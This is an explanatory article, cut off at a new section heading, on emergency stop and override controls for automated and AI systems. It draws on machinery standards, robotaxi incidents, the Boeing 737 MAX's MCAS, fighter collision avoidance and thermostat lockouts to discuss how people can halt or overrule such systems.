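# Emergency stop and override controls for AI systems that limit human choice

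## What is an emergency override, and which AI systems need one?

An emergency override is a control that lets a person halt an automated system or cancel something it is doing. Factory machines have long had such controls, often as a red button. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the range of systems for which people want them. AI systems steer vehicles, carry out office tasks through other software, rank what people read, and recommend decisions to doctors and officials. Some can injure people, while others narrow what a person can do or is likely to choose. In the second case, an override protects personal autonomy, a person's capacity and opportunity to direct their own life by reasons they accept, though philosophers disagree about what that takes. Engineers also use "autonomy" to mean a machine's ability to work without human help, and increasing this ability can reduce personal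 autonomy.

### Stopping, overriding, taking over, opting out

Many cars have an emergency braking system, which detects a likely collision ahead, warns the driver and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. The system can mistakenly brake hard when, for example, the driver is about to pass a car that is turning off the road.

An override is a human act that replaces or cancels one decision or action of a system that otherwise keeps running. For example, a driver can override automatic emergency braking by pressing the accelerator to the floor. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which covers cars and light vans, requires in its original text that the driver be able to interrupt the braking with a positive action of this kind, one that shows the driver is aware of the situation. The system stays on and may brake again a minute later.

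An emergency stop halts the running system itself, at once or in a set order, because of danger. Under the same regulation, the driver of a car can't do this at speed. If the manufacturer fits an off switch, using it must take at least two deliberate actions, and it must not work above 10 km/h. Trucks can differ. According to Ford's manual for its F-Max truck, the driver can cancel braking already under way by pushing the accelerator down fully, until it presses a button at the end of its travel, or by switching the system off. The pedal cancels only that instance of braking and leaves the system on.

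If the truck driver presses that switch in the yard, before setting out, he is opting out, which means he uses the truck without its automated part. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), as adopted, limits how long this choice can last by requiring emergency braking to return to normal operation each time the driver starts the vehicle. The regulation also requires that the driver be able to mute the warnings easily, without affecting the braking.

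In a takeover, a human assumes direct control of a task that the system was performing. For example, on some London Underground lines a driver can take manual control if the automatic system fails. Emergency braking is hardly an example, since the driver was driving all along. The design studio IF, which cites the Underground case in its description of override controls for AI services, warns that the moment of takeover can itself increase the risk to the user or other people. The user may also have to go back to a point before the failure to take over.

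These acts are harder to separate in a truck cab than on paper, because the software has to infer the driver's intention from how he uses the controls. The vehicle-inspection company DEKRA (2023) tested trucks from three manufacturers and found that in one of them even moderate braking by the driver switched off the emergency brake assistant. The software treated braking as an instruction to switch off, though a driver who brakes presumably wants the truck to slow down.

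A stop also leaves the system in some state, and the safe state is the one in which it does the least harm. That state is not always "off". For example, a stationary truck is harmless in a depot but dangerous in a motorway lane, and switching off a moving truck's brake assistant leaves the truck moving with one less protection.

### Who holds the control

This example looks simple because the driver has two roles. He is an affected person, someone whose options or treatment depend on the system, and also its overseer, the person who watches it and can intervene. The motorist behind him is also affected but can't intervene in the system.

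*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of oversight, using the example of a hospital AI tool that marks possible bleeding in head scans. In real-time oversight, a radiologist who spots an error can correct that patient's report before any harm follows. In systemic oversight, people watch for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy across many cases, and they may redesign or retrain it. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance by requiring the developer to retrain the model. The patient has none of these controls. One person can fill several of the oversight roles, as when the radiologist both uses the tool and reports a pattern of errors to those who can change it.

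Different controls protect different people. The radiologist's correction fixes one report but doesn't change the tool, while suspending the tool protects only later patients. Truck drivers and public authorities likewise have different controls over automatic braking. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation of certain Freightliner and Western Star trucks after drivers reported braking with no obstacle present. According to the agency's announcement, quoted in *AEBs ready for prime time* in the trucking magazine Overdrive, some of these trucks came to a complete stop in the travel lane. An investigation can lead to a recall of every truck with the fault, but it doesn't help a driver whose truck brakes this afternoon. Pressing the accelerator may help that driver, though it doesn't protect other drivers from the fault.

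When an AI system makes decisions about people, the person with the most at stake may have no control over it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, mentions systems that identify suspected welfare fraud and automatically trigger consequences before any official can intervene. He argues that humans must be able to veto such decisions, which may wrongly affect people who share a characteristic such as dual citizenship. But a caseworker's veto helps a claimant only if the caseworker uses it. The European Union's AI Act likewise gives the overseer the stop control it requires for high-risk systems.

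Even the overseer may have less power to intervene than their formal role suggests. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer needs permission to act, the skill and willingness to do so, a correct understanding of the situation, and an action that is available in time and addresses the risk. A button on the overseer's screen meets only a small part of these requirements. Gaube and colleagues warn that when the requirements are not met, an organisation can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

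### Systems that recommend and systems that act

People don't need a special control to refuse an AI system's recommendation. A doctor can order a different test, and a reader can scroll past. But when a system acts, the action takes effect unless somebody prevents it. Herrmann sees the greatest risk where AI is coupled directly to the physical world, as in transport, manufacturing and weapons, and where its decisions take effect automatically without a check. These systems most clearly need a stop or an override.

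Which of the two groups a system belongs to depends on what happens after its output. In one of Herrmann's examples, an AI component in a warehouse system decides that the firm should reorder an item. Another AI system may then choose the supplier and schedule the transport, or ordinary software or a clerk may place the order. If the clerk places every order without question, the component's output is a recommendation in form only. Herrmann therefore wants a human to be able to review and adjust the order before it goes ahead in all three cases.

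The best-known list of the steps between pure advice and unsupervised action comes from work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished ten levels of automation. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank meant to counter a popular belief that a system was either automated or not. The right-hand column below adds what a human can still refuse at each level.

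| Level | What the computer does | What the human can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the human has already decided | Everything; the human makes the decision |
| 2 | Helps by working out the options | Any option |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | The suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the human may or may not perform | The action, by not performing it |
| 5 | Selects an action and performs it if the human approves | The action, by withholding approval |
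| 6 | Selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it | The action, by objecting before it starts |
| 7 | Does the whole job, then reports what it did | Nothing in advance |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if the human asks | Nothing in advance |
| 9 | Does the whole job and itself determines whether to report | Nothing in advance, and the human may never learn of it |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Nothing in advance, and the human may never learn of it |

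Humans can refuse an action beforehand up to level 6, but not from level 7 onward. The change from level 5 to level 6 deserves as much attention, because a distracted human who doesn't respond blocks the action at level 5 but lets it proceed at level 6.

The scale does not fully describe emergency braking. For a car approaching another car, the United Nations rule requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before the brakes engage, if the system can foresee the collision early enough. This is formally level 6, though for most drivers it must be close to level 7. Yet the driver can still cancel the braking after it has begun. The scale has no level for this because it treats an action as a single event that a human either prevents or does not, but when an action takes time, a human may still be able to stop it at any point while it is under way.

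Shneiderman (2020) objected more generally to using a single scale, on which more automation means less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. The braking car partly supports him, since it brakes by itself but still lets the driver override it by pressing the accelerator. Other critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on how to use them. Sheridan replied that the 1978 report was never meant to provide any. The scale is still useful for the narrower purpose of finding the last moment at which a person can veto an action.

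### A full stop or a temporary intervention

Herrmann bases his account on the point that a person may object to what a system is doing without wanting it to stop. An emergency stop ends the process, and somebody must then restart it, which can be awkward. An intervention, in Herrmann's sense, changes the system's behaviour for a limited time or a single case. The system stays active in the background and resumes normal behaviour when the time is up, when some event occurs, or when the user tells it to.

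His main example is again the truck's brake assistant. At motorway entrances, cars cut in close ahead and the assistant brakes when the driver does not want it to. Some drivers switch it off there and forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time, after which it would come back on and signal that it was active. The European rule also addresses this forgetting by requiring the system to come back on at the next start, but a long-distance driver may cover hundreds of kilometres before then.

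How often drivers do this depends on the system. The European Transport Safety Council's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 500 truck drivers by its German member organisation. It found that 59% did not use their assistance systems continuously, and 53% found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying. Only 5% turned off emergency braking, compared with 56% for lane keeping. These figures are self-reported, and some drivers may have been reluctant to admit turning off emergency braking, which is more dangerous. Even so, they suggest that forgotten brake assistants are a smaller problem than Herrmann's example might suggest, and that drivers commonly want to be rid of intrusive systems.

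People tend to make the opposite mistake with a true emergency stop. Herrmann argues that they avoid pressing it because it may cause a costly interruption and a slow restart. Instead, they let the process run or resort to workarounds that nobody planned or permitted. The disruption a control causes therefore affects how safe it is, since a stop button that loses a plant half a day's output will go unused in many situations that call for it.

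Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much mental effort, especially planning, they demand. His first example is a car that parks itself. A driver who parks by hand checks and corrects the car's movement every 100 to 500 milliseconds, but with automatic parking she only picks the space and starts the manoeuvre. At level 1, she sees small children approaching and halts the car until they have passed. The only planning this takes is judging when to resume. At level 2, she notices that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree, so she takes over and parks it herself. At level 3, she leaves the car in charge but changes a setting for this one occasion so that it turns further from the tree. She could get a similar result by standing in front of the tree so that the sensors detect an obstacle, though Herrmann says this takes courage.

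The parking example goes no further, and for the higher levels he turns to other equipment:

- At level 4 the user experiments. A plant operator who doubts a warning that a pump is about to fail raises the alarm threshold, then checks whether the new setting would still have caught earlier failures.
- At level 5 the change applies to the future, as when a householder reduces the garden watering for some days and cannot see at once whether the choice was right.
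- At level 6 several processes depend on one another. Someone delays a number of appliances in a smart home until the sun is back, and has to keep the side effects in mind.

The levels also apply to decisions about separate cases. Delaying one warehouse order until a storm passes is level 1, and changing the rule for which goods count as urgent is level 3.

Herrmann derived this ranking from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not test it on users. He found isolated examples, such as the party mode of a heating system, but no complete interface to test. The ranking is still plausible. Someone who sees children behind a moving car has time to stop it but not to reconsider its settings, so an emergency control has to work at the lowest level of effort. Herrmann asks that the controls for an intervention be as quick to reach as an emergency stop button,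 and that everyone affected be able to tell when the intervention begins and ends.

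## How does an emergency stop work in a machine or a driverless car?

Engineers worked out the rules for emergency stops on factory machinery, and two international standards record them. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015), sets the general principles, and IEC 60204-1 (IEC, 2016) covers the electrical side. Both cover machinery, not road cars, but the same problems arise in a driverless car and are harder to solve there.

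### The red button

Under ISO 13850, a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The person must also be able to decide to press the button without considering the effects, so the designer has to make sure beforehand that pressing it creates no new danger. A worker then doesn't have to fear that the stop will hurt someone, but Herrmann warns that the cost of halting production may still deter her.

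An emergency stop takes priority over all other functions in every operating mode. If the program orders a robot arm to move while the stop is active, the arm stays still. Other protective functions, such as fire suppression or a mechanism that frees a trapped person, must keep working.

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into categories by what happens to the power that drives the moving parts. A category 0 stop cuts that power at once, and the parts coast to a halt or a mechanical brake stops them. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until they bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on, as when a robot arm holds its position between two tasks.

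An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 2 leaves the motors able to move again if the controller malfunctions. The IEC allows an exception where cutting the power would add a danger, as it could if a motor is holding up a heavy load. The machine must then check that it is standing still, and remove the power safely if it is not.

Once someone has pressed the button, the stop stays in force until a person resets it by hand, and start commands have no effect on the stopped equipment until then. The reset itself must not start the machine. It only permits a restart, which takes a separate action. Otherwise, if a worker pressed the button and reached in to free a jammed part, a colleague could crush her hand by releasing the button from the other end of the line.

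ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other protections, never as a replacement for them. An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button, and a worker whose sleeve is caught in a machine's rollers may be unable to do either.

### Why the stop has its own circuit

An ordinary controller reads the machine's sensors and operates its motors and valves. If the stop command had to pass through that controller, one fault could both cause the danger and block the stop. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator for sites with major hazards, therefore calls for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the controller. Even with separate wiring, two systems can fail together because they share a power supply, a room or a faulty maintenance procedure. A second copy of the same controller adds little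 protection against such failures, since both copies contain the same software errors.

The regulator's figures illustrate the benefit of independence. The regulator does not accept a claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. It assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action about one time in ten. If these failures are independent, a dangerous fault that the operator doesn't correct should occur about once in 114 years. If the control fault also blanks the operator's screen, the interval drops to about eleven years.

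There is more reason to keep the emergency stop separate from the control software when a learning system runs the machine, because nobody can list in advance everything it may do. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to stay within a defined task and movement space. It also requires that nothing they learn change the limits of their safety functions in a way that could create a hazard. According to HSE's older guidance, the stop signal can normally act directly on the contactor, the heavy switch that feeds the motor. This is a simple way to keep the software from interfering with the stop.

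The stop circuit must also be safe when it fails. If the button worked by sending a signal, a cut cable would disable it, and nobody might notice until an emergency. Engineers therefore usually design the circuit so that a steady supply of power keeps the machine running and losing that supply stops it. In one of HSE's examples, power holds a valve open against a spring, which closes the valve if the electricity or compressed air fails. This design causes some unnecessary stops, because a loose connector also halts the machine.

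Under IEC 60204-1, equipment with wireless controls must monitor the link, warn the operator before the link fails, and stop the machine if the link stays down for longer than a set time. When the link returns, the machine must wait for someone to restart it. According to a note in the standard, some machines may have to reach a predetermined state before they stop, because an automatic stop could itself be hazardous. This is especially important for a vehicle in traffic.

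### Choosing the safe state

The European Union's AI Act requires the stop control for a high-risk system to halt it "in a safe state". Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects that the requirement doesn't specify what counts as a safe state. Engineers have to decide this for each machine by working out which dangers remain after the stop and what the machine needs to stay stopped.

The main danger of a circular saw is its moving blade, so the safe state is a still blade with the power off. Because the blade keeps spinning after the power is cut, the Machinery Regulation requires an automatic brake on woodworking machines if someone could touch the tool while it slows down. A category 1 stop can also use the motor to slow the blade before cutting the power. But Perez points out that an abrupt halt can injure riders on an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button.

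A chemical reactor may be at its most dangerous just after somebody switches everything off. An exothermic reaction gives off heat, which cooling and stirring carry out of the vessel. If these stop, the temperature rises and the reaction speeds up, producing heat even faster. The plant therefore has to shut down in sequence. It might first close the feed and keep the coolant and stirrer running, then inject a chemical that slows the reaction if the temperature still climbs. It turns off the pumps only when the vessel is cool.

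The safe state of such a reactor depends on supplies that can themselves fail. According to HSE's *Reliability of utilities*, most plant "fails safe" when it loses electricity, water or compressed air, but the exceptions need back-up supplies. HSE also asks for tests of the whole back-up system. Running the standby generator doesn't show whether it will start automatically or whether the switchgear will carry its power to the pumps.

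The safest state a driverless car can reach on a motorway depends on what has failed. Stopping in a live lane exposes it to the traffic behind. The hard shoulder is safer and the next exit is safer still, but to reach either, the car needs working sensors and steering, and a system that may be faulty must keep driving for some seconds. A car that has lost one camera may be able to leave the motorway. If it has lost its steering, it can do little more than brake where it is and flash its hazard lights.

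An independent circuit can apply a car's brakes, but it can't find a gap in the next lane without much of the equipment that drives the car. This limits how far engineers can separate the car's emergency stop from its controller.

### The distance a stop takes

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* covers *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car travels 225 ÷ 10, or 22.5 metres, and takes three seconds to stop.

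If a remote operator's command to brake arrives two seconds late, the car covers 15 × 2 = 30 metres at full speed before it starts to slow, so it needs 52.5 metres in all to stop. It would still be travelling at 54 km/h after 22.5 metres, where a car that braked without the delay would have stopped.

The car travels farther during the delay than while braking if the delay exceeds *v*/2*a*, which is 1.5 seconds in this example. At 30 metres a second, roughly motorway speed, braking takes 90 metres and the two-second delay adds 60. Even over a perfect connection, a person could easily take two seconds to see a hazard on a screen, understand it and press a button. Remote staff therefore can't serve as a car's emergency brake. Perez similarly argues that no rule can shorten the time a train takes to brake, but regulators can limit speeds and set distances between vehicles so that the stop is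 still good enough.

### How a robotaxi stops

Waymo, an American company owned by Google's parent, operates robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers. A passenger can press a button on the screen or in the app to pull over, and the software then looks for a suitable place. This is a request to end the trip early, not an emergency stop in ISO's sense, because the car may drive some distance before it stops. A button that braked hard in the lane could cause a collision, and a passenger in the back seat can't easily judge the traffic behind. But a passenger who sees a danger that the software has missed may need the car to stop sooner than the pull-over button allows.

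A driverless car company's remote staff can help a car that meets something unusual. At Waymo, they mainly respond to requests from the car's software, which keeps control of the driving. If the car can't continue the trip, it brings itself to a "minimal-risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. That may mean parking at the kerb or, at worst, stopping in the lane.

The Machinery Regulation, which does not cover road cars, sets stricter rules for autonomous mobile machines such as those in warehouses. A remote supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must still perform its safety functions by itself while carrying out these orders. A machine that needs this supervision must be unable to operate without it. This last rule causes little disruption in a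 fenced yard, but if it applied to driverless cars on public roads, one network fault could stop the whole fleet.

### A car that moved again

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the robotaxi began to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to about 7 miles an hour, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

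California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. In its recall filing, Cruise described the fault as the car trying to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

The car had followed a rule that makes sense after many minor collisions, when clearing the lane protects everyone. If its first halt had been a factory emergency stop, ISO 13850 would not have allowed it to move again until a person had reset the stop. But holding every robotaxi in place after every bump would leave many of them blocking traffic. A narrower rule would hold the car until somebody has checked, but only when it may have hit a person or can't tell what it hit. This would still block some lanes, but it would avoid repeating the worst outcome.

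### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could handle them, and some cars waited in the road for a reply. Videos described in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) showed several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

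Such a queue grows quickly. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive, 500 requests are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car waits five minutes for an answer. A check that makes one car safer can therefore leave many cars stopped when they all need it at once.

Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Clearing them was partly a matter of moving them in the right order, as with the steps in shutting down a chemical plant. A comment published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars might have to move first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately may not be able to coordinate this.

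The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned of what could happen if cars lost contact with remote staff during a flood, fire or earthquake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Waymo's remedy was a software update to let the cars cross dark junctions more decisively, which in effect made this stop safer by relying less on human confirmation.

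A larger failure followed in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped and could not move. Some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026).

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats one passenger's account of using the controls in a stopped driverless car. The car stopped after a turn, and the screen showed a message to stay inside with the seat belt on because staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an employee, who blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The door button worked, and the passenger got out and walked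 away.

Unlocked doors were much less useful on the ring road. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* quoted a traffic officer who said that some passengers hesitated to step into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Some reportedly spent nearly two hours in their cars. Passengers could call for help or get out, but they had no control that would move the car to the side of the road. Police reported no injuries, although 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) mentions several rear-end collisions.

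Police called the cause a "system failure". The same Chinese commentary says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal-risk stop on the spot. Baidu has not confirmed this. If the commentary is right, each car stopped as a wireless crane should when it loses its signal, but this was dangerous because the cars were in traffic. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require a car to handle a lost connection with its own onboard system rather than rely on remote assistance.

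Chinese authorities resumed robotaxi authorisations in July after a suspension of several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*). By August, people in some outer districts of Wuhan could order an Apollo Go car again. FintecDaily noted in September that the company had still not published the cause of the failure or the changes it had made.

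## What happens when a machine is built to overrule its user?

Some systems deliberately limit what a person can do, whereas the passengers stranded in Wuhan couldn't move their cars because something had failed. These systems push an aircraft's nose down, keep a car from starting or hold a house at a fixed temperature. Anyone who wants to overrule them needs a way to take back control and enough time to use it. In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, the pilots formally had final authority over the aircraft but could not keep control of it.

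### How the 737 MAX overpowered its pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, mounted higher and farther forward. In some steep manoeuvres, they made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. This pushes the nose down and makes the column heavier to pull. MCAS works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It is rule-based and does not use machine learning.

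The original version of MCAS relied on a single sensor of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. According to the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020), a false high reading made MCAS turn the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took a little over nine seconds. Either pilot could stop or reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel. But releasing the switch reset the software, and if the reading was still high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

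The thumb switch overrode the system for only five seconds, and each push started from wherever the stabiliser then stood. A pilot who undid 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time would therefore have 2.5 degrees of nose-down tilt left after five rounds, as much as one full push.

To stop MCAS permanently, a pilot had to flip two cutout switches on the console between the seats. These cut power to the stabiliser's motor, which disabled both MCAS and the thumb switches, so the pilots could then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand. The stop control thus removed the easiest way to undo what MCAS had already done, and a crew did best to level the aircraft with the thumb switches before cutting the power.

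One crew stopped MCAS on 28 October 2018, after it began pushing down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX that was flying from Bali to Jakarta with a faulty sensor. A third person in the cockpit helped the two pilots work out what was happening, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). The captain used switches to cut the power, restored it, and cut it again when the pushes resumed. After landing, he reported some of the warnings but not the nose-down movements or his use of the switches.

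The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault, and it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators, reports more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in about the last six minutes. The captain countered one after another with his thumb switch while the first officer searched a checklist for unreliable airspeed and answered air traffic control. About a minute before the crash, the captain handed over the controls. The first officer's nose-up inputs were mostly shorter than the captain's, and the tilt built up until he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force (about 42 kilograms).

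These pilots had the cutout switches within reach, but they were trying to solve a different problem. The false reading had also made the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The flight manual did not mention MCAS. Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirInsight, found that the crew had no immediate indication linking the nose-down movement to the procedure that would have stopped it.

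Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and act at once. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but the NTSB found that the test left out the other alarms a failed sensor would cause. CBS News reported that Boeing counted on a response in about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator in 2012. The stabiliser turns about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and can complete the full 2.5 degrees in ten.

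After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. It reasoned from the safe flight of 28 October that an average crew could identify the failure and correct it with existing procedures. The second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, casts doubt on that judgement, because this crew did use the switches. They cut the power after MCAS's second push, when the captain had reversed only part of the tilt. The aircraft still pulled strongly nose-down, and the forces needed to trim it by hand were "unbearable", according to a description quoted by FlightGlobal. The crew apparently turned the power back on so that the motor could help. MCAS pushed again five seconds after two brief nose-up inputs, and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

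Regulators grounded the aircraft, and the FAA let it return in November 2020 with different software. MCAS now compares the readings from two sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Many older systems that push the nose down already required two sensors to agree, according to the aviation site Code7700. MCAS also pushes only once each time the angle rises too high, and using the thumb switch no longer sets off another push. Finally, the push is limited so that the pilot can override it and control the aircraft with the column alone.

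Pilots got new training and procedures, but the FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure. This is better protection than a more prominent cutout switch would have been, because a pilot who misreads the situation for 30 seconds can still fly the aircraft.

### Limits that a pilot can't pull through

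Boeing designed MCAS to change how the controls feel, whereas Airbus deliberately built limits on the pilot into its modern airliners, called flight-envelope protection. Computers translate the pilot's sidestick movements into commands to the control surfaces. In normal operation, they prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding the angle of attack at which it would stall, even if the pilot holds the stick fully to one side or fully back.

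Because of these limits, a pilot who sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick all the way back at once and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can safely fly. Without them, she would have to judge how far she could pull without stalling while trying to miss the hill. On Boeing's 777, by contrast, the pilot can exceed comparable limits by using more force, so the final decision is hers, but she risks pulling too hard.

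An Airbus pilot who thinks the computers are wrong cannot simply override them with the stick. The pilot has to switch off some of the units that supply the computers with air data, which makes the computers fall back to a mode with fewer protections. A Lufthansa crew had to do this in November 2014, when two of the three angle sensors on their A321 froze at the same reading after take-off from Bilbao. The computers discarded the third sensor, which was correct, because it disagreed with the other two, and then lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. The pilots had to hold the stick back until they had consulted engineers on the ground and switched off an air-data unit.

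The redesigned MCAS is vulnerable to the same kind of shared failure. If ice froze both of its sensors at the same high angle, their readings would still agree, so the software wouldn't detect a fault. The pilots would then depend on the limits on how often and how far the software can push the nose down.

Removing the protection can also be dangerous, particularly when it happens without warning. In 2009, ice blocked the speed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the computers dropped their protection against stalling. The pilots then had full authority over the aircraft but lacked the understanding they needed to use it, and they pulled the aircraft into a stall from which it never recovered. All 228 people on board died. The NTSB compares this accident with the two MAX crashes because in all three, a burst of failure messages did not lead the crew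 to the right procedure.

### A rescue at the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot only when a crash is seconds away. Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they miss the terrain. Auto GCAS continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the ground. When almost no margin is left, it flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

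The designers of the Air Force's ground collision avoidance system followed three rules, in order of priority: the system must do no harm, it must not get in the pilot's way, and it must prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighters, interprets the second rule to mean that the system should activate only when a ground collision would otherwise follow. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last because fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground as part of their work, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

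Acting late also makes the system's judgement more reliable. Ten seconds before impact, a diving pilot may well be about to pull up, but one second before the last possible recovery, there are few explanations left except that the pilot is in trouble. A human supervisor would be too slow to decide this late, just as remote staff are too slow to brake a car in an emergency. Defence Blog notes that the system has an override function, so the pilot still has the final say. The pilot can use it during the manoeuvre, but the manoeuvre needs no input, so it also works when the pilot is unconscious.

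The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) saved an unconscious pilot in what Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, counts as its fourth confirmed save. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Neither page is dated, and the second count is probably lower because it is older.

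The laboratory also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The published tallies don't include how often the system has pulled up unnecessarily, which matters for judging the first two rules. Still, a dozen saved aircraft is strong evidence, because each would very probably have crashed otherwise.

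### The speed limit and the thermostat

Most people will encounter this kind of control in a car or at home, where the stakes on any one day are lower and the reasons for refusing are more varied. Since July 2024, the European Union has required every new car sold there to have intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit from road signs, maps or both. When the driver exceeds it, the car may sound a warning, vibrate, push back against the driver's foot or reduce engine power.

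None of these may prevent the driver from going faster, so "speed limiter" is a misleading name for the system. If the car reduces power, the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, which takes about a second. The driver can also switch the whole system off, but it comes back on at the next start, as emergency braking does.

The override is necessary because the car can get the limit wrong. A camera may pick up a 50 km/h sign on a slip road beside a motorway. If the car then enforced 50 in traffic moving at 120, it would create a worse danger than speeding. An override also makes the system less effective against drivers who speed on purpose. The EU accepted that drawback, and the feature works as a reminder to people who would rather keep to the limit.

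On 30 August 2022, the electricity company Xcel Energy locked the smart thermostats of about 22,000 customers in Colorado for several hours, so they could not turn up their air conditioning on a hot afternoon. Some reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). All the affected customers had joined a voluntary programme that paid a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year in return for letting Xcel adjust their thermostats when demand for power was high.

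In the programme's first six years, customers could always override these adjustments. This time the company declared an energy emergency, which it blamed on an unexpected power-plant outage and heavy air conditioning use, and customers could no longer override the adjustments. They could only wait, or perhaps find a way to run the air conditioner without its thermostat.

No sensor gave a false reading here, and nobody was incapacitated. Xcel's case was that customers had consented and that the override protected other people, since a few warm homes are better than a blackout that also stops the lifts and the hospital's air conditioning. But customers who had overridden the thermostat every previous summer could reasonably have expected to be able to do so again. Someone who agrees in April to a warmer house in August may not foresee that a sick relative will be staying there. Xcel could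 have let such a household opt out for the day, perhaps for a fee, and still kept most of the savings, because the grid can get the large total reduction it needs without every home taking part.

### A car that won't let a drunk person drive

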